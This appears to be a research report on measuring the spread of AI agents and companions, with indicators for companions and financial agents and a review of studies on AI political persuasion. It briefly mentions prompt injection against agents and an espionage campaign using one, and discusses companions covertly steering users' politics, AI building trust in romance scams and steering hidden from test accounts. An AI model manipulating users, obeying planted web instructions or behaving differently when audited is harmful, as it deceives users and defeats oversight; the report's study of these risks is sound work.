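*FP-Agent* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of AI bot. Some collect training data, some build search indexes, some fetch a page when a user asks a chatbot a question, and browsing agents carry out tasks on websites. HUMAN Security, a firm that sells protection against bots, reported that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms had grown by 7,851% in a year, according to Fortune (2026). That is roughly an 80-fold increase, but without the starting level we can't tell how common such agents are. They were probably rare, since Cloudflare found that all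 AI bots other than Google's main crawler made up 4.2% of page requests in 2025, and HUMAN Security still attributes 67.5% of AI traffic to training crawlers.

Many agents are also hard to recognise. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 30 agents they studied published both a stable name and the network addresses they use, which would let a website verify them. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. The maker of one agent, Browser Use, advertises that the agent browses "like a human".

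*Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) examined one site's records of pages that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity fetched for their users. It counted a request only if it carried the assistant's name and Cloudflare had verified it. Almost all the counted requests came from ChatGPT. Less than 0.2% came from Claude, and none came from Perplexity, because Cloudflare had not verified any requests in its name. The result could reflect which assistants the site's readers use, or only which companies make their software easy to verify.

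Researchers can also try to identify agents by their behaviour. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a website with small tasks that software and people tend to do differently. One button, for example, appeared only when the mouse moved over a panel. A person has to find it with the mouse, but an agent that reads the page's code may go straight to it. The site recorded mouse movements, the timing of requests and technical details of each connection. A simple program used these records to tell six agents, human visitors and traditional crawlers apart with 100% accuracy.

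The researchers obtained that result on their own site, with agents they had instructed themselves. A real website would also receive visits from agents that were new to the program, and a provider could change its agent's behaviour to avoid detection. The technique also reduces people's privacy, because a website that tracks every visitor closely enough to detect agents will collect a lot of information about its human visitors. Kang and colleagues cite earlier research in which websites could remove 78–85% of a user's anonymity within a minute, using similar behavioural clues.

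Employers have an easier task because they can search their own computers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes how several common agents store their list of MCP servers in a known file in the user's folder. By looking for this file, an employer can tell that an agent is installed even when it isn't running, which can help it find agents its staff use without permission. The public learns about these agents only if the employer shares what it finds.

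### Incident reports

Researchers learn of some agents because something goes wrong. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database gather reports of harm involving AI systems. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for 8 of the 30 agents they studied. These range from weaknesses that security researchers demonstrated in Comet, where the agent could take commands from text on a web page, to a real cyber-espionage campaign that used Claude Code.

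These reports show how agents fail outside a laboratory, but not how often, since nobody knows how many tasks agents complete without trouble. An incident also enters the record only if somebody notices it, recognises that an agent was responsible and tells others. This took two months for the false tip to the Philadelphia police, even though Anthropic had run the agent itself.

Counting incidents can also make careful companies look worse than careless ones, because a company that never looks for failures will have few to report. Staufer and colleagues found information in all eight safety fields for only one product, Claude Code, which is also on their list of agents with incidents.

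### Identifiers and activity records

Governments or companies could have agents leave better traces, rather than search for existing ones. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), AI governance researcher Alan Chan and colleagues assessed three ways to do this: giving agents identifiers, monitoring them while they work, and logging their activity.

ChatGPT Agent already has one form of identifier, a digital signature that it adds to each request it sends to a website. The website checks the signature with a matching key that OpenAI publishes. Another program can copy the agent's name, but it can't produce a valid signature without OpenAI's private key. ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents in the Index that signed its requests.

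A signature of this kind identifies the product, but a shop can't learn from it that the agent is acting for Ana or that she set a limit of $80. A fuller identifier could link the agent to a responsible person and to its *mandate*, the recorded authority a principal gives an agent.

An activity record covers what happens next. In the case of Ana's savings, it would list the web pages the agent read, the commands it issued, the permissions it had and the transfer it made. If a criminal had planted instructions on one of those pages, an investigator could find the page and see what the agent did after reading it. Ideally, someone other than a company that may be liable for the loss would keep the record.

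The table compares the six instruments.

| Instrument | What researchers learn | Who can collect it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product survey, such as the AI Agent Index | What companies disclose about their agents | Anyone | How people use them; private and specialised agents |
| Usage logs | Actions, length of tasks, supervision | The provider | Other providers' agents; checks outside the logged system |
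| Tool counts | Which tools exist and how often people download them | Anyone | Private tools; whether agents use the tools |
| Web traffic | Requests to websites | Website owners and network companies | Agents that pass as people; activity outside the web |
| Incident reports | How particular agents failed | Anyone who learns of a failure | Unnoticed failures; how often agents fail |
| Identifiers and activity records | Which agent acted, and what it did | Providers, websites and other services | Agents without identifiers or records |

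Researchers can offset some of these gaps by using the instruments in sequence. A tool for a Coinbase cryptocurrency wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025, and Coinbase announced a wallet for agents on its website around mid-year. Stein notes that surveys of regulated companies had not yet detected such wallets when he wrote. But surveys can cover private systems that never appear on GitHub, especially if a regulator can compel answers. A regulator could use tool counts to decide what to ask about, and then question the companies concerned.

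Even combining these sources would leave some groups underrepresented. Researchers can learn most about software developers from public tools and logs, and about half of the downloads of tools that let agents take actions come from the United States. Researchers can learn little this way about lonely teenagers who use companion apps, or about trading firms that write their own tools and have good commercial reasons to keep them secret.

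### What compulsory reporting could add, and its cost in privacy

Nearly all of this evidence comes from what companies and developers chose to publish. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is probably not enough and that governments may need to make reporting mandatory. The effect on privacy would depend on what companies had to report.

Companies can disclose much of the missing information without revealing anything about their customers. This includes whether they tested an agent, who ran the tests and how a user can stop the agent. Requiring companies to disclose it could fill many of the 135 empty safety entries. Companies concerned about giving away trade secrets or helping attackers could send sensitive details to a regulator and publish a summary.

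No current instrument provides totals for agent use. If every large provider had to report how many agents were active each month, what share could spend money and what share worked without step-by-step approval, researchers could compare companies and follow trends. They could also judge how common incidents are, since ten harmful payments in a thousand is a far higher rate than ten in a billion. The privacy risk would be modest as long as each total covered many people. However, that safeguard would also hide rare uses, as it does in Anthropic's study. A regulator could ask to examine small groups more closely, but it would need strict limits on who could see the data.

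Complete activity records would be far more intrusive. Ana's would reveal her bank balance, what she reads and the nut allergy in her household. A companion's records could contain things a person has told nobody else. If a government collected activity records centrally, it would create the kind of surveillance that Lazar and Cuéllar want the law to prevent. It would be safer for providers to keep the records for a limited time and release them to the user, or to an investigator with a court order, though the stored records could still be stolen.

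The case for compulsory reporting is therefore strongest for facts about products, serious incidents and broad totals, and weak for routine access to what individuals' agents do. Reporting duties would also miss agents that people run on their own computers with no provider to file a report. Seven of the 30 agents in the Index have openly published software frameworks, which people can run this way. Finding all of those agents would mean inspecting private machines, and better statistics would not justify that intrusion.

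## What to measure for AI companions and financial agents

Lazar and Cuéllar named companions and financial agents as the signs to watch, but they did not say what researchers should count. The total number of users could mislead, because a million people who tried a companion once are probably less exposed to manipulation than a hundred thousand who confide in one every night.

### Four tests for a leading indicator

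A good leading indicator changes early enough for someone to act before the harm occurs. It has a known link to the harm, so when it rises, the harm becomes more likely. Researchers can measure it the same way repeatedly, which lets them see a trend. And a company can't easily improve the figure without reducing the danger.

One possible measure is the share of agent payments that go through without the principal's approval. This share could rise well before any large loss, and a link between the two is plausible because nobody checks these payments for mistakes. A payment company could report the share every month. But a provider can easily game it by adding a "confirm" button that people press without reading, which can bring the share down to zero. Recording how often people refuse a payment would help show whether they are checking.

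Downloads of companion apps are a worse indicator. They are easy to count, but they don't show whether people form relationships with the companions, and a company can increase them by advertising.

The link to harm is the hardest of the four to establish. Most of the indicators below have a plausible but unproven link to democratic harm, so they are candidates that later evidence may rule out. A few, such as payment disputes, usually appear only after something has gone wrong for someone, though a rise in disputes could still warn of wider trouble.

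### How many people use AI as a companion

*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as a companion only if it can keep up a long-term relationship with its user. An app sold as a virtual girlfriend clearly qualifies, but whether ChatGPT does depends largely on how a person uses it. Surveys handle this ambiguity in different ways.

The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. If asking for advice counted as companionship, the share of companion users would rise from 33% to at least 68%.

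Small changes of wording matter too. Gault writes in one place that 33% "used it as a companion" and in another that they "had an AI companion". A student who talked to a chatbot through one bad evening might agree with the first statement but not the second. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports on a survey for Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, in which more than a third of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries said they had an AI companion. Most of them found it easier to open up to the software than to talk to certain friends or family members. The two surveys produced similar totals, but that could be partly luck, since they covered different sets of countries and may have asked different questions.

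Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises families about technology, used a much broader category. It asked a nationally representative sample of 1,211 children aged 9 to 17 about AI chatbots and companions together. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), from its Youth AI Safety Institute, reports that 65% had used AI in their free time at least once, and that 47% of teenagers and 26% of children aged 9 to 12 used it at least weekly. These figures do not distinguish children who ask a chatbot about volcanoes from those who tell it about being bullied.

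In another Common Sense survey, from March 2026, 67% of children had tried a chatbot at least once, according to EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 67% of U.S. Children Ages 9 to 17 Have Tried* (2026). The difference between 65% and 67% doesn't establish a trend, because the questions differ and, in a random sample of 1,211 people, chance alone can move such a result by almost three percentage points either way.

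Use is also a poor measure of attachment. Only 11% of the teenagers who used AI told Common Sense that they enjoyed it "a lot", and only 4% of all the children surveyed named ChatGPT as the one platform they couldn't live without. In the Gallup survey, almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. If a third of young people in each country had an AI friend, the average across the survey, about 16% of young Australians and 4% of young Poles would have an AI friendship they rated as high quality. Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness led them to AI, AI made them lonelier, or something else explained both.

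There is some reason to count general assistants as well as apps sold as companions. Hwang and colleagues surveyed 303 users of AI companions, then had 110 of them talk once a week for four weeks to a plain chatbot with no companion features. At first these people saw the chatbot quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. Because they all already had a companion, they may have carried their habits over to the new chatbot, so the study can't show how a newcomer would react. Children also mix practical and emotional uses. Chatterjee (2026), in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, reported that most say they use chatbots both for homework and when they are stressed, lonely or anxious. A count limited to companion apps would miss much of this use.

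For anyone concerned with democracy, the biggest gap in these surveys is that they cover children and young adults, while most voters are older. The youngest children in the Common Sense sample won't vote until about 2035. A yearly survey of adults with separate questions about purpose and frequency ("In the past week, have you talked to an AI system for company or emotional support?") would be more useful than another large study of teenagers.

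### Seven indicators for companions

| Indicator | Definition | Data source | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular use | Share of the population that uses an AI companion at least weekly | Repeated surveys | No separate figure. For AI of any kind, 47% of US teenagers and 26% of US children aged 9 to 12 (Youth AI Safety Institute) |
| General assistants as companions | Share that uses a product such as ChatGPT for friendship or emotional support | Surveys that ask about purpose; providers' logs | No separate figure. For AI of any kind, 33% of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries (Gault) |
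| Lasting memory | Share of companion users whose product keeps personal details between conversations | Product documents; tests; provider reports | No regular figure |
| Starting contact | Share of companion users who receive messages they did not prompt | Test accounts; provider reports | No regular figure |
| Acting in accounts | Share of companion users who let it act in their email, calendar, shopping or bank accounts | Provider reports | No regular figure |
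| Change of owner | Sales and mergers that give someone new control of a companion, with the number of users affected | Company filings; news reports | No regular list |
| Paid or political steering | Replies that favour a product, party or cause because someone paid for or ordered it | Audits; contracts; whistleblowers | No regular figure |

Nobody seems to publish regular figures for the five indicators of what companions can do and who controls them. Researchers could collect several of them fairly cheaply. To test for memory, they could open an account, mention an invented sister who is ill, and ask a week later how the family is. The same account would show whether and how often the companion sends unprompted messages. Researchers would need to weight the results by each app's number of users. Suppose nine small apps with 10,000 users each have lasting memory and one large app with 910,000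 users does not. Then 90% of the apps have lasting memory, but only 9% of users have an app with this feature.

Memory matters because a companion that knows what frightens or flatters someone could be used to manipulate that person more effectively. Unprompted messages let the company choose when to contact the user, such as the evening before an election. Access to accounts would let a companion go beyond persuasion and donate money or sign a petition in its user's name.

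A change of owner could suddenly alter the risk, even if the software stays the same. If Ana had told a companion about her debts, her health and her doubts about the government, a new owner could acquire those records and benefit from her trust in the product. This indicator is also hard to game because a large sale leaves legal traces, although a private investor may be able to gain influence without such a sale.

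Of the seven, steering is the closest to the harm itself and the hardest to observe. Auditors could create accounts that differ only in the user's stated age or politics, ask the same questions from each one every month and compare the replies. A sudden shift towards one party would deserve an explanation, but it wouldn't prove that anyone had paid for it, because the provider might have switched to a model with different leanings. Investigators would need the provider's instructions to the model and its commercial contracts to tell which had happened. Auditors could also miss steering that the provider applies only to certain users, or turns off for accounts that look like tests.

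### What is known about agent payments and trading

Financial agents are similarly hard to define, which makes them hard to count. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American nonprofit FinRegLab, found that companies sometimes call a financial advice chatbot an "agent" even though it can't take any action. Simple trading bots, on the other hand, have carried out investments within fixed limits for years. A useful count would include a payment only if a language model agent chose the payee, the amount or the timing. It would include the $78 Ana's agent pays after filling her basket, but not her monthly standing order for the rent or a purchase she makes herself after an agent recommends it.

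Few measurements exist of how many payments AI agents make. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year, but *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reported that the company did not disclose how many came from agents. Its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors that the agent business "remains very small" next to Visa's total and that few consumers were using it yet. Visa also said it had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected to double that number within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). The number of partners does not measure payment volume, which could vary widely from one partner to another.

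The nearest thing to a global figure is an estimate, which Mastercard cited in July 2026, that agents account for 0.4% of e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of e-commerce value. This implies that the average agent purchase is worth about half as much as the average online purchase. Hobart-Williams describes these transactions as "agent-mediated", a term that might include purchases where the agent only helped to choose. Applying the 0.4% to Visa's total would not give a valid count of agent payments, because that total also includes payments in shops.

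Some analysts expect agent commerce to reach $5 trillion by 2030, and others expect a tiny fraction of that. Forecasts this far apart are not much use for planning, and they should not be recorded as measurements. The four Uber rides that agents booked in Halloween week are a real measurement, but they cover only one company. The growth in public payment tools that Stein counted shows that developers are preparing for agent payments, but it does not show that people are making them.

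Visa expects automatic invoice payments between businesses to be among the first widely adopted uses of financial agents. If so, surveys of shoppers would miss the early growth, and a central bank or regulator would do better to survey companies' finance departments.

Trading is harder still to measure. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, describes more ambitious autonomous trading as moving from prototypes to early deployment, but this judgement about direction doesn't measure volume. An exchange's figures for automated trading won't provide that volume either, because they also include orders from conventional programs, which were trading long before language models could. Regulators would probably have to ask trading firms to mark the orders chosen by language model agents.

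### Five indicators for financial agents

| Indicator | Definition | Data source | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live mandates | Number of mandates in force, with the total they allow agents to spend | Banks, card networks and wallet companies | No established figure |
| Agent-initiated transactions | Number and value of payments and trades in which the agent chose the payee or asset, amount or timing | Payment companies; exchanges; brokers | Payments: an estimated 0.4% of e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of value, on a possibly wider definition (Hobart-Williams). Trades: no established figure |
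| Share without confirmation | Share of those transactions, by value, that no person approved individually | Providers' logs; payment companies | No established figure |
| Disputes and reversals | Agent transactions that someone contests or reverses, per 10,000 | Card networks; banks; complaints bodies | No established figure |
| Supplier concentration | Sum of the squared shares of the companies whose models drive the agents | Provider reports; surveys by regulators | No published shares for financial agents |

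Live mandates may be the best early sign, because people have to grant authority before agents can use it. The spending limits matter more than the number of mandates. A million mandates with a limit of $20 a day expose at most $20 million a day, while ten thousand business mandates with a limit of $200,000 a day expose up to $2 billion a day.

Judging from product design, the share of agent purchases made without confirmation is probably still low. OpenAI made ChatGPT Agent ask for approval at checkout and, at its launch in 2025, trained it to refuse bank transfers, as Quick and colleagues note. Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, expects people to give agents more freedom only as they gain confidence through use, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026). If he is right, the share will rise gradually, and a monthly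 series would show the change. A sudden jump would more likely mean that a provider had changed its default settings.

Mastercard also expects agents to increase demand for fraud protection and help with disputes, as PYMNTS reported in *Mastercard Says Cards Will Power the Prompt Economy* (2026). But Mastercard sells both services, and its expectation doesn't show how often customers dispute agents' payments. To measure that, banks would have to record which payments agents made and agree on what counts as a mistake. If Ana's agent buys the wrong brand of oat milk, she may ask the shop for a refund, complain to the provider or keep the milk, and only some of those choices leave a record. A provider could also keep its official dispute rate low by refunding unhappy customers before they contact the bank. This would help customers but hide errors, so the indicator should include such refunds.

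### Working out the concentration index

To measure how far a few suppliers dominate a market, in this case the market for the models behind financial agents, economists use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. It is the sum of the squares of their market shares. For three suppliers with 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the calculation is:

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38

The index is 1 if a single supplier has the whole market and close to 0 if there are a large number of tiny suppliers. Dividing 1 by the index makes it easier to interpret. Here 1 ÷ 0.38 is about 2.6, so the market is as concentrated as one with 2.6 suppliers of equal size. If the two smaller suppliers merged, the market would have two equal suppliers and the index would rise to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

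The index depends on what the shares measure. Suppose the three suppliers have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of agents, but the largest supplier's customers move much more money, making the shares by value 80, 15 and 5 per cent. The index is then 0.64 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.665. Value is the better basis for measuring the risk to markets. Shares of regular users would make more sense for companions, where the concern is influence over people.

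Nobody can calculate the concentration index for financial agents without market shares, but it is possible to estimate a rough lower limit for general-purpose agents. Apart from Chinese products, nearly all the general-purpose agents in the AI Agent Index run on models from three companies. With three suppliers, the concentration index is at least 0.33, its value when their shares are equal. The figure for these non-Chinese agents is therefore likely to be about 0.33 or higher, unless the few that use other companies' models are very popular.

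Gong's model of financial markets rightly treats the concentration of infrastructure and the diversity of models as separate influences on systemic risk. Two companies may train similar models that both sell on the same bad news, in which case the concentration index understates the risk. Two banks might use one supplier's model with such different data and instructions that their agents rarely act alike. Gong also includes how much autonomy agents have, how directly their decisions lead to trades, and how much supervisors can see. Gong has not fully tested this theoretical model against data, so regulators can use it to help choose what to measure but not to determine which values are dangerous.

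### When a reading should prompt closer study

No research yet establishes the level at which any of these indicators becomes dangerous. Thresholds for further study can still be useful, and they can be fairly low because a false alarm would lead to an unnecessary research project, not a ban. Researchers should set them in advance, or it will be too easy to explain away each new reading. The values below are starting points that researchers should replace when they have better data.

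For companions, a reasonable trigger would be when 10% of a country's adults use them weekly for company or emotional support. An ordinary national survey of 1,000 people would then include about 100 such users, enough for a first comparison of their political views and habits with everyone else's. More than 10% of young people may already use companions this way, so it makes sense to start with them.

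A single verified case of secret political steering would call for a closer look, regardless of any percentage. So would the sale of a companion with more than a million regular users, or a decision by a provider of that size to turn on unprompted messages or account access by default. Researchers should run their audit questions both before and after such a change, so they should start now with the largest products.

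A detailed study of agents' payments would be sensible once they reach 1% of e-commerce by value. That is five times the estimate Mastercard cited, and still low enough to leave time for a response. A regulator might look sooner if agents made more than a tenth of their payments, by value, without anyone's approval.

A dispute rate for agent payments twice that of ordinary online payments would also justify an inquiry, provided there are enough payments to rule out chance. If one in 1,000 ordinary payments leads to a dispute, two disputes among 1,000 agent payments could easily be chance, but 2,000 among a million could not.

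The threshold for concentration should depend on how much trading agents do. A concentration index of 0.5 hardly matters while agents do so little business, but it would matter a lot if agents from two suppliers were placing a tenth of the orders on a stock exchange. Supervisors could reasonably start with any market where agents account for 1% of trading by value and the index is above 0.33. To identify these markets, they would first have to require firms to report both figures.

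## Whether AI companions can change their users' political views

The indicators for companions are worth tracking only if a companion can change what its users believe or do about politics. Nobody seems to have tested this directly on people devoted to a companion, but researchers have tested most of the steps separately. They found that chatbots are very good at changing minds in a conversation about politics, but poor at it when they have to slip politics into a conversation about something else.

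### Why a relationship might work where advertising fails

Lazar and Cuéllar note that targeted advertising, both commercial and political, has a poor record of persuading people. They argue that a relationship should work better than this one-way communication because people form their beliefs and values partly by looking to others. We give a claim more weight when it comes from someone we trust, and if we also admire that person, we may agree just to win their approval.

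They call exploiting such a bond *social manipulation*. A human manipulator may spend months winning over one person and get nothing for it, but an AI companion could keep up thousands of these relationships at once for very little money.

Suppose a political movement wants to convince Ana that voting is pointless. Lazar and Cuéllar describe three ways it could use a companion to do this. A member of the movement could befriend her online and then let an AI write most of his messages, stepping in only at decisive moments. The movement could instead have an AI pose as a person from the start and run the whole friendship. Or Ana could knowingly befriend an AI companion, and the movement could later gain control of it, perhaps by buying the company, and secretly change its instructions. The takeover may be the hardest for her to guard against, because she already knows that her friend is software,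 so checking whether it is a real person would not reveal the manipulation.

All three depend on the same chain of events. Ana has to talk to the companion regularly, become attached to it and trust what it tells her. Someone then has to steer the conversation towards a political goal, and she has to change a belief or act as a result. If each of these five steps had an independent 50% chance of happening, the whole chain would happen for only about 3% of users. The real share could be higher, since strongly attached users are probably also more trusting. Lazar and Cuéllar admit that nobody yet knows how effective companions will be, and that realistic experiments would be hard to run and possibly very unethical.

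### Attachment and trust

The best evidence on attachment comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to control how strongly it tried to form a relationship with the user. They made five versions, ranging from cold and formal (−1) to warm (+1). The +1 version also joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of its own.

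In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version of the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and randomly chose which models would remember earlier chats. In the year before the main trial, 33% of its participants had used AI for company or emotional support, and 8% did so weekly.

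People who talked to the warm versions felt sadder when their conversations ended than people who talked to the cold ones, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. This distress grew over the month in every group and grew faster with warmer models, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Meanwhile, their enjoyment declined. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Their sense that the model understood them also declined. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern from research on addiction, in which people want something more while liking it less. About 23% of participants individually showed this pattern. Talking to a warm model for a month did not measurably improve participants' emotional or social health.

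Attachment peaked at a warmth setting of about +0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 would sit at +0.28 on the same scale. Ordinary assistants are therefore already fairly close to the setting that creates the most attachment, and a provider could reach it without designing a seductive character. Memory of past conversations had little effect on most outcomes.

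The 6-point difference is modest, but the trial may well understate how attached people become to a companion they sought out, because its participants were ordinary members of the public talking to a model the researchers had chosen for them. Across all versions, participants rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100, far above their scores for the other signs of attachment. A manipulator could learn a lot from what they shared.

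People can be fond of a friend and ignore his politics, so attachment doesn't guarantee trust. The clearest sign that an AI can use an emotional bond to get people to comply with a request comes from research on fraud. Romance scammers spend weeks building an emotional connection before they ask for money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) compared how well an AI agent and human operators built this kind of trust. Participants trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operators.

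That result supports the impostor version of social manipulation, in which the target believes the AI is a person. It is less informative about politics, because a scammer needs the victim to act only once, while a political manipulator often needs a belief to last as the person keeps talking to family and reading the news.

### What a single conversation can do

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 AI models could change the political views of 76,977 UK adults. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. When the researchers told the models to rely on facts and evidence, participants' agreement with the assigned position rose by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale.

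The experiments also tested whether conversation is more persuasive than one-way messages, as Lazar and Cuéllar's argument implies. Conversation was 41% more persuasive with one model and 52% more persuasive with another. Those figures imply that reading a single 200-word message still moved people by about 7 points, so most of conversation's effect in these experiments did not depend on any exchange.

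Chatbots can change how people see candidates too. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this effect in three countries in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Brief chats moved potential voters towards the candidate they liked less, even in the run-up to the 2024 presidential election between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Nature Asia (2025) noted that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect might differ in a real campaign.

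Newer models are more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with debating champions, professional fundraisers and the winners of a persuasion tournament, offering prizes of up to £1,000. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the fundraisers by 5.9. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the average for AI.

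The models' persuasive advantage seems to come from the number of claims they make. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and for both humans and models, the number of claims very closely predicted the size of the effect. When the researchers limited the models to human message length and writing speed, they made about 12 claims and were no more persuasive than debaters with extra coaching. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

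The 2025 experiments count against the social manipulation argument. Giving a model personal information about the person it was talking to added only 0.43 points to its persuasive effect. Telling it to use deep canvassing, a technique built on listening and sharing experiences, made it less persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies, credits the models' success to their many factual claims, which a summary on AIhub contrasts with mastery of psychological manipulation. If Rand is right, a companion that chats in short, affectionate messages would lack the main thing that makes AI persuasive. It could still be effective, because the models writing at human length and speed were as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

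How much facts matter is also unsettled. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. Instructions to use facts made Anthropic's models and xAI's Grok somewhat more persuasive but nearly halved the persuasive effect of OpenAI's GPT-5. People's opinions changed more when messages urged them to do something, but there was no clear difference when messages cited sources and numbers. These last two results are only correlations, since a chatbot may be more likely to urge action when the person is already starting to agree.

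Chen and colleagues also directly compared AI chats with campaign advertising. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college fees, a chat with AI raised support by 20 percentage points and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The comparison covered one issue, and the video lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words.

None of these experiments could test the effect of a relationship, because a relationship can't form in ten minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their persuaders and listeners were strangers, and that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. AI's advantage over human persuaders might disappear if the human were a trusted friend. By the same reasoning, an AI that had become a trusted friend might be more persuasive than any of the chatbots in these studies.

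Most of AI's persuasive effect fades. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of it remained after a month. In the contest with expert humans, the effect of AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. A companion could return to the subject every week, but it is still unknown whether repetition maintains a changed opinion or just becomes tiresome.

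People can also resist if they know an AI may be trying to persuade them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some participants a general warning before the chat, which helped protect them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that models persuade less when people see them as politically biased. Someone who secretly took over a companion would therefore have good reason to avoid making its users suspicious.

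### Getting people to act

A manipulator may be able to get people to act politically without changing their minds. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their own names and email addresses. Chatting with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

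The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most differed from those that got the most signatures. Arguing from facts about the issue worked well on opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign, at 16.2 points. Mixing all the techniques reached 23.7 points, and helping people plan when and how they would act reached 21.2. The effects on opinion were mostly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the effects on signing were mostly among those who already did.

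This finding makes companions more worrying in one respect, because a companion that knows Ana's views could encourage her to act on them at the right moment. If its owner wanted to help one party, it could remind only that party's supporters to vote. Each reminder would be true and even helpful, so a user would have nothing to complain about. Nobody seems to have tested selective reminders. The effect might be considerably smaller for voting, which takes much more effort than signing a petition.

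### Steering people who came to talk about something else

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects, from baseball to sinus treatments. The episode showed that a widely used chatbot can suddenly start promoting one political story. However, the remarks were hard to miss, and a company that wanted to influence people would presumably be more subtle. The episode also provides no evidence that anyone's opinion changed.

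Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested subtle persuasion. They built an assistant with the usual features, including web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, when people had grown used to it, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group had an assistant with secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. It was told to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive chat about basic income at the end.

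Velez and colleagues chose basic income to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. Politicians rarely talk about it, so most people don't hold firm views on it. It is also easy to bring up when someone asks about jobs, money or automation. AI companies have some interest in the policy too, so one of them might plausibly promote it.

The table compares the two kinds of persuasion. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, which allows comparison across different questions.

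| | Covert steering for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the sentences that mentioned basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| Increase in people's sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

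The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero, and the one-percentage-point shift was not distinguishable from zero. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

The main obstacle was that the assistant had few opportunities to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the steered assistant had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Even so, the assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. A separate test during the first four weeks supports this explanation. When the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, a hidden slant in favour of social media moved their views by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 0.1 standard deviations of that shift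 remained three weeks later.

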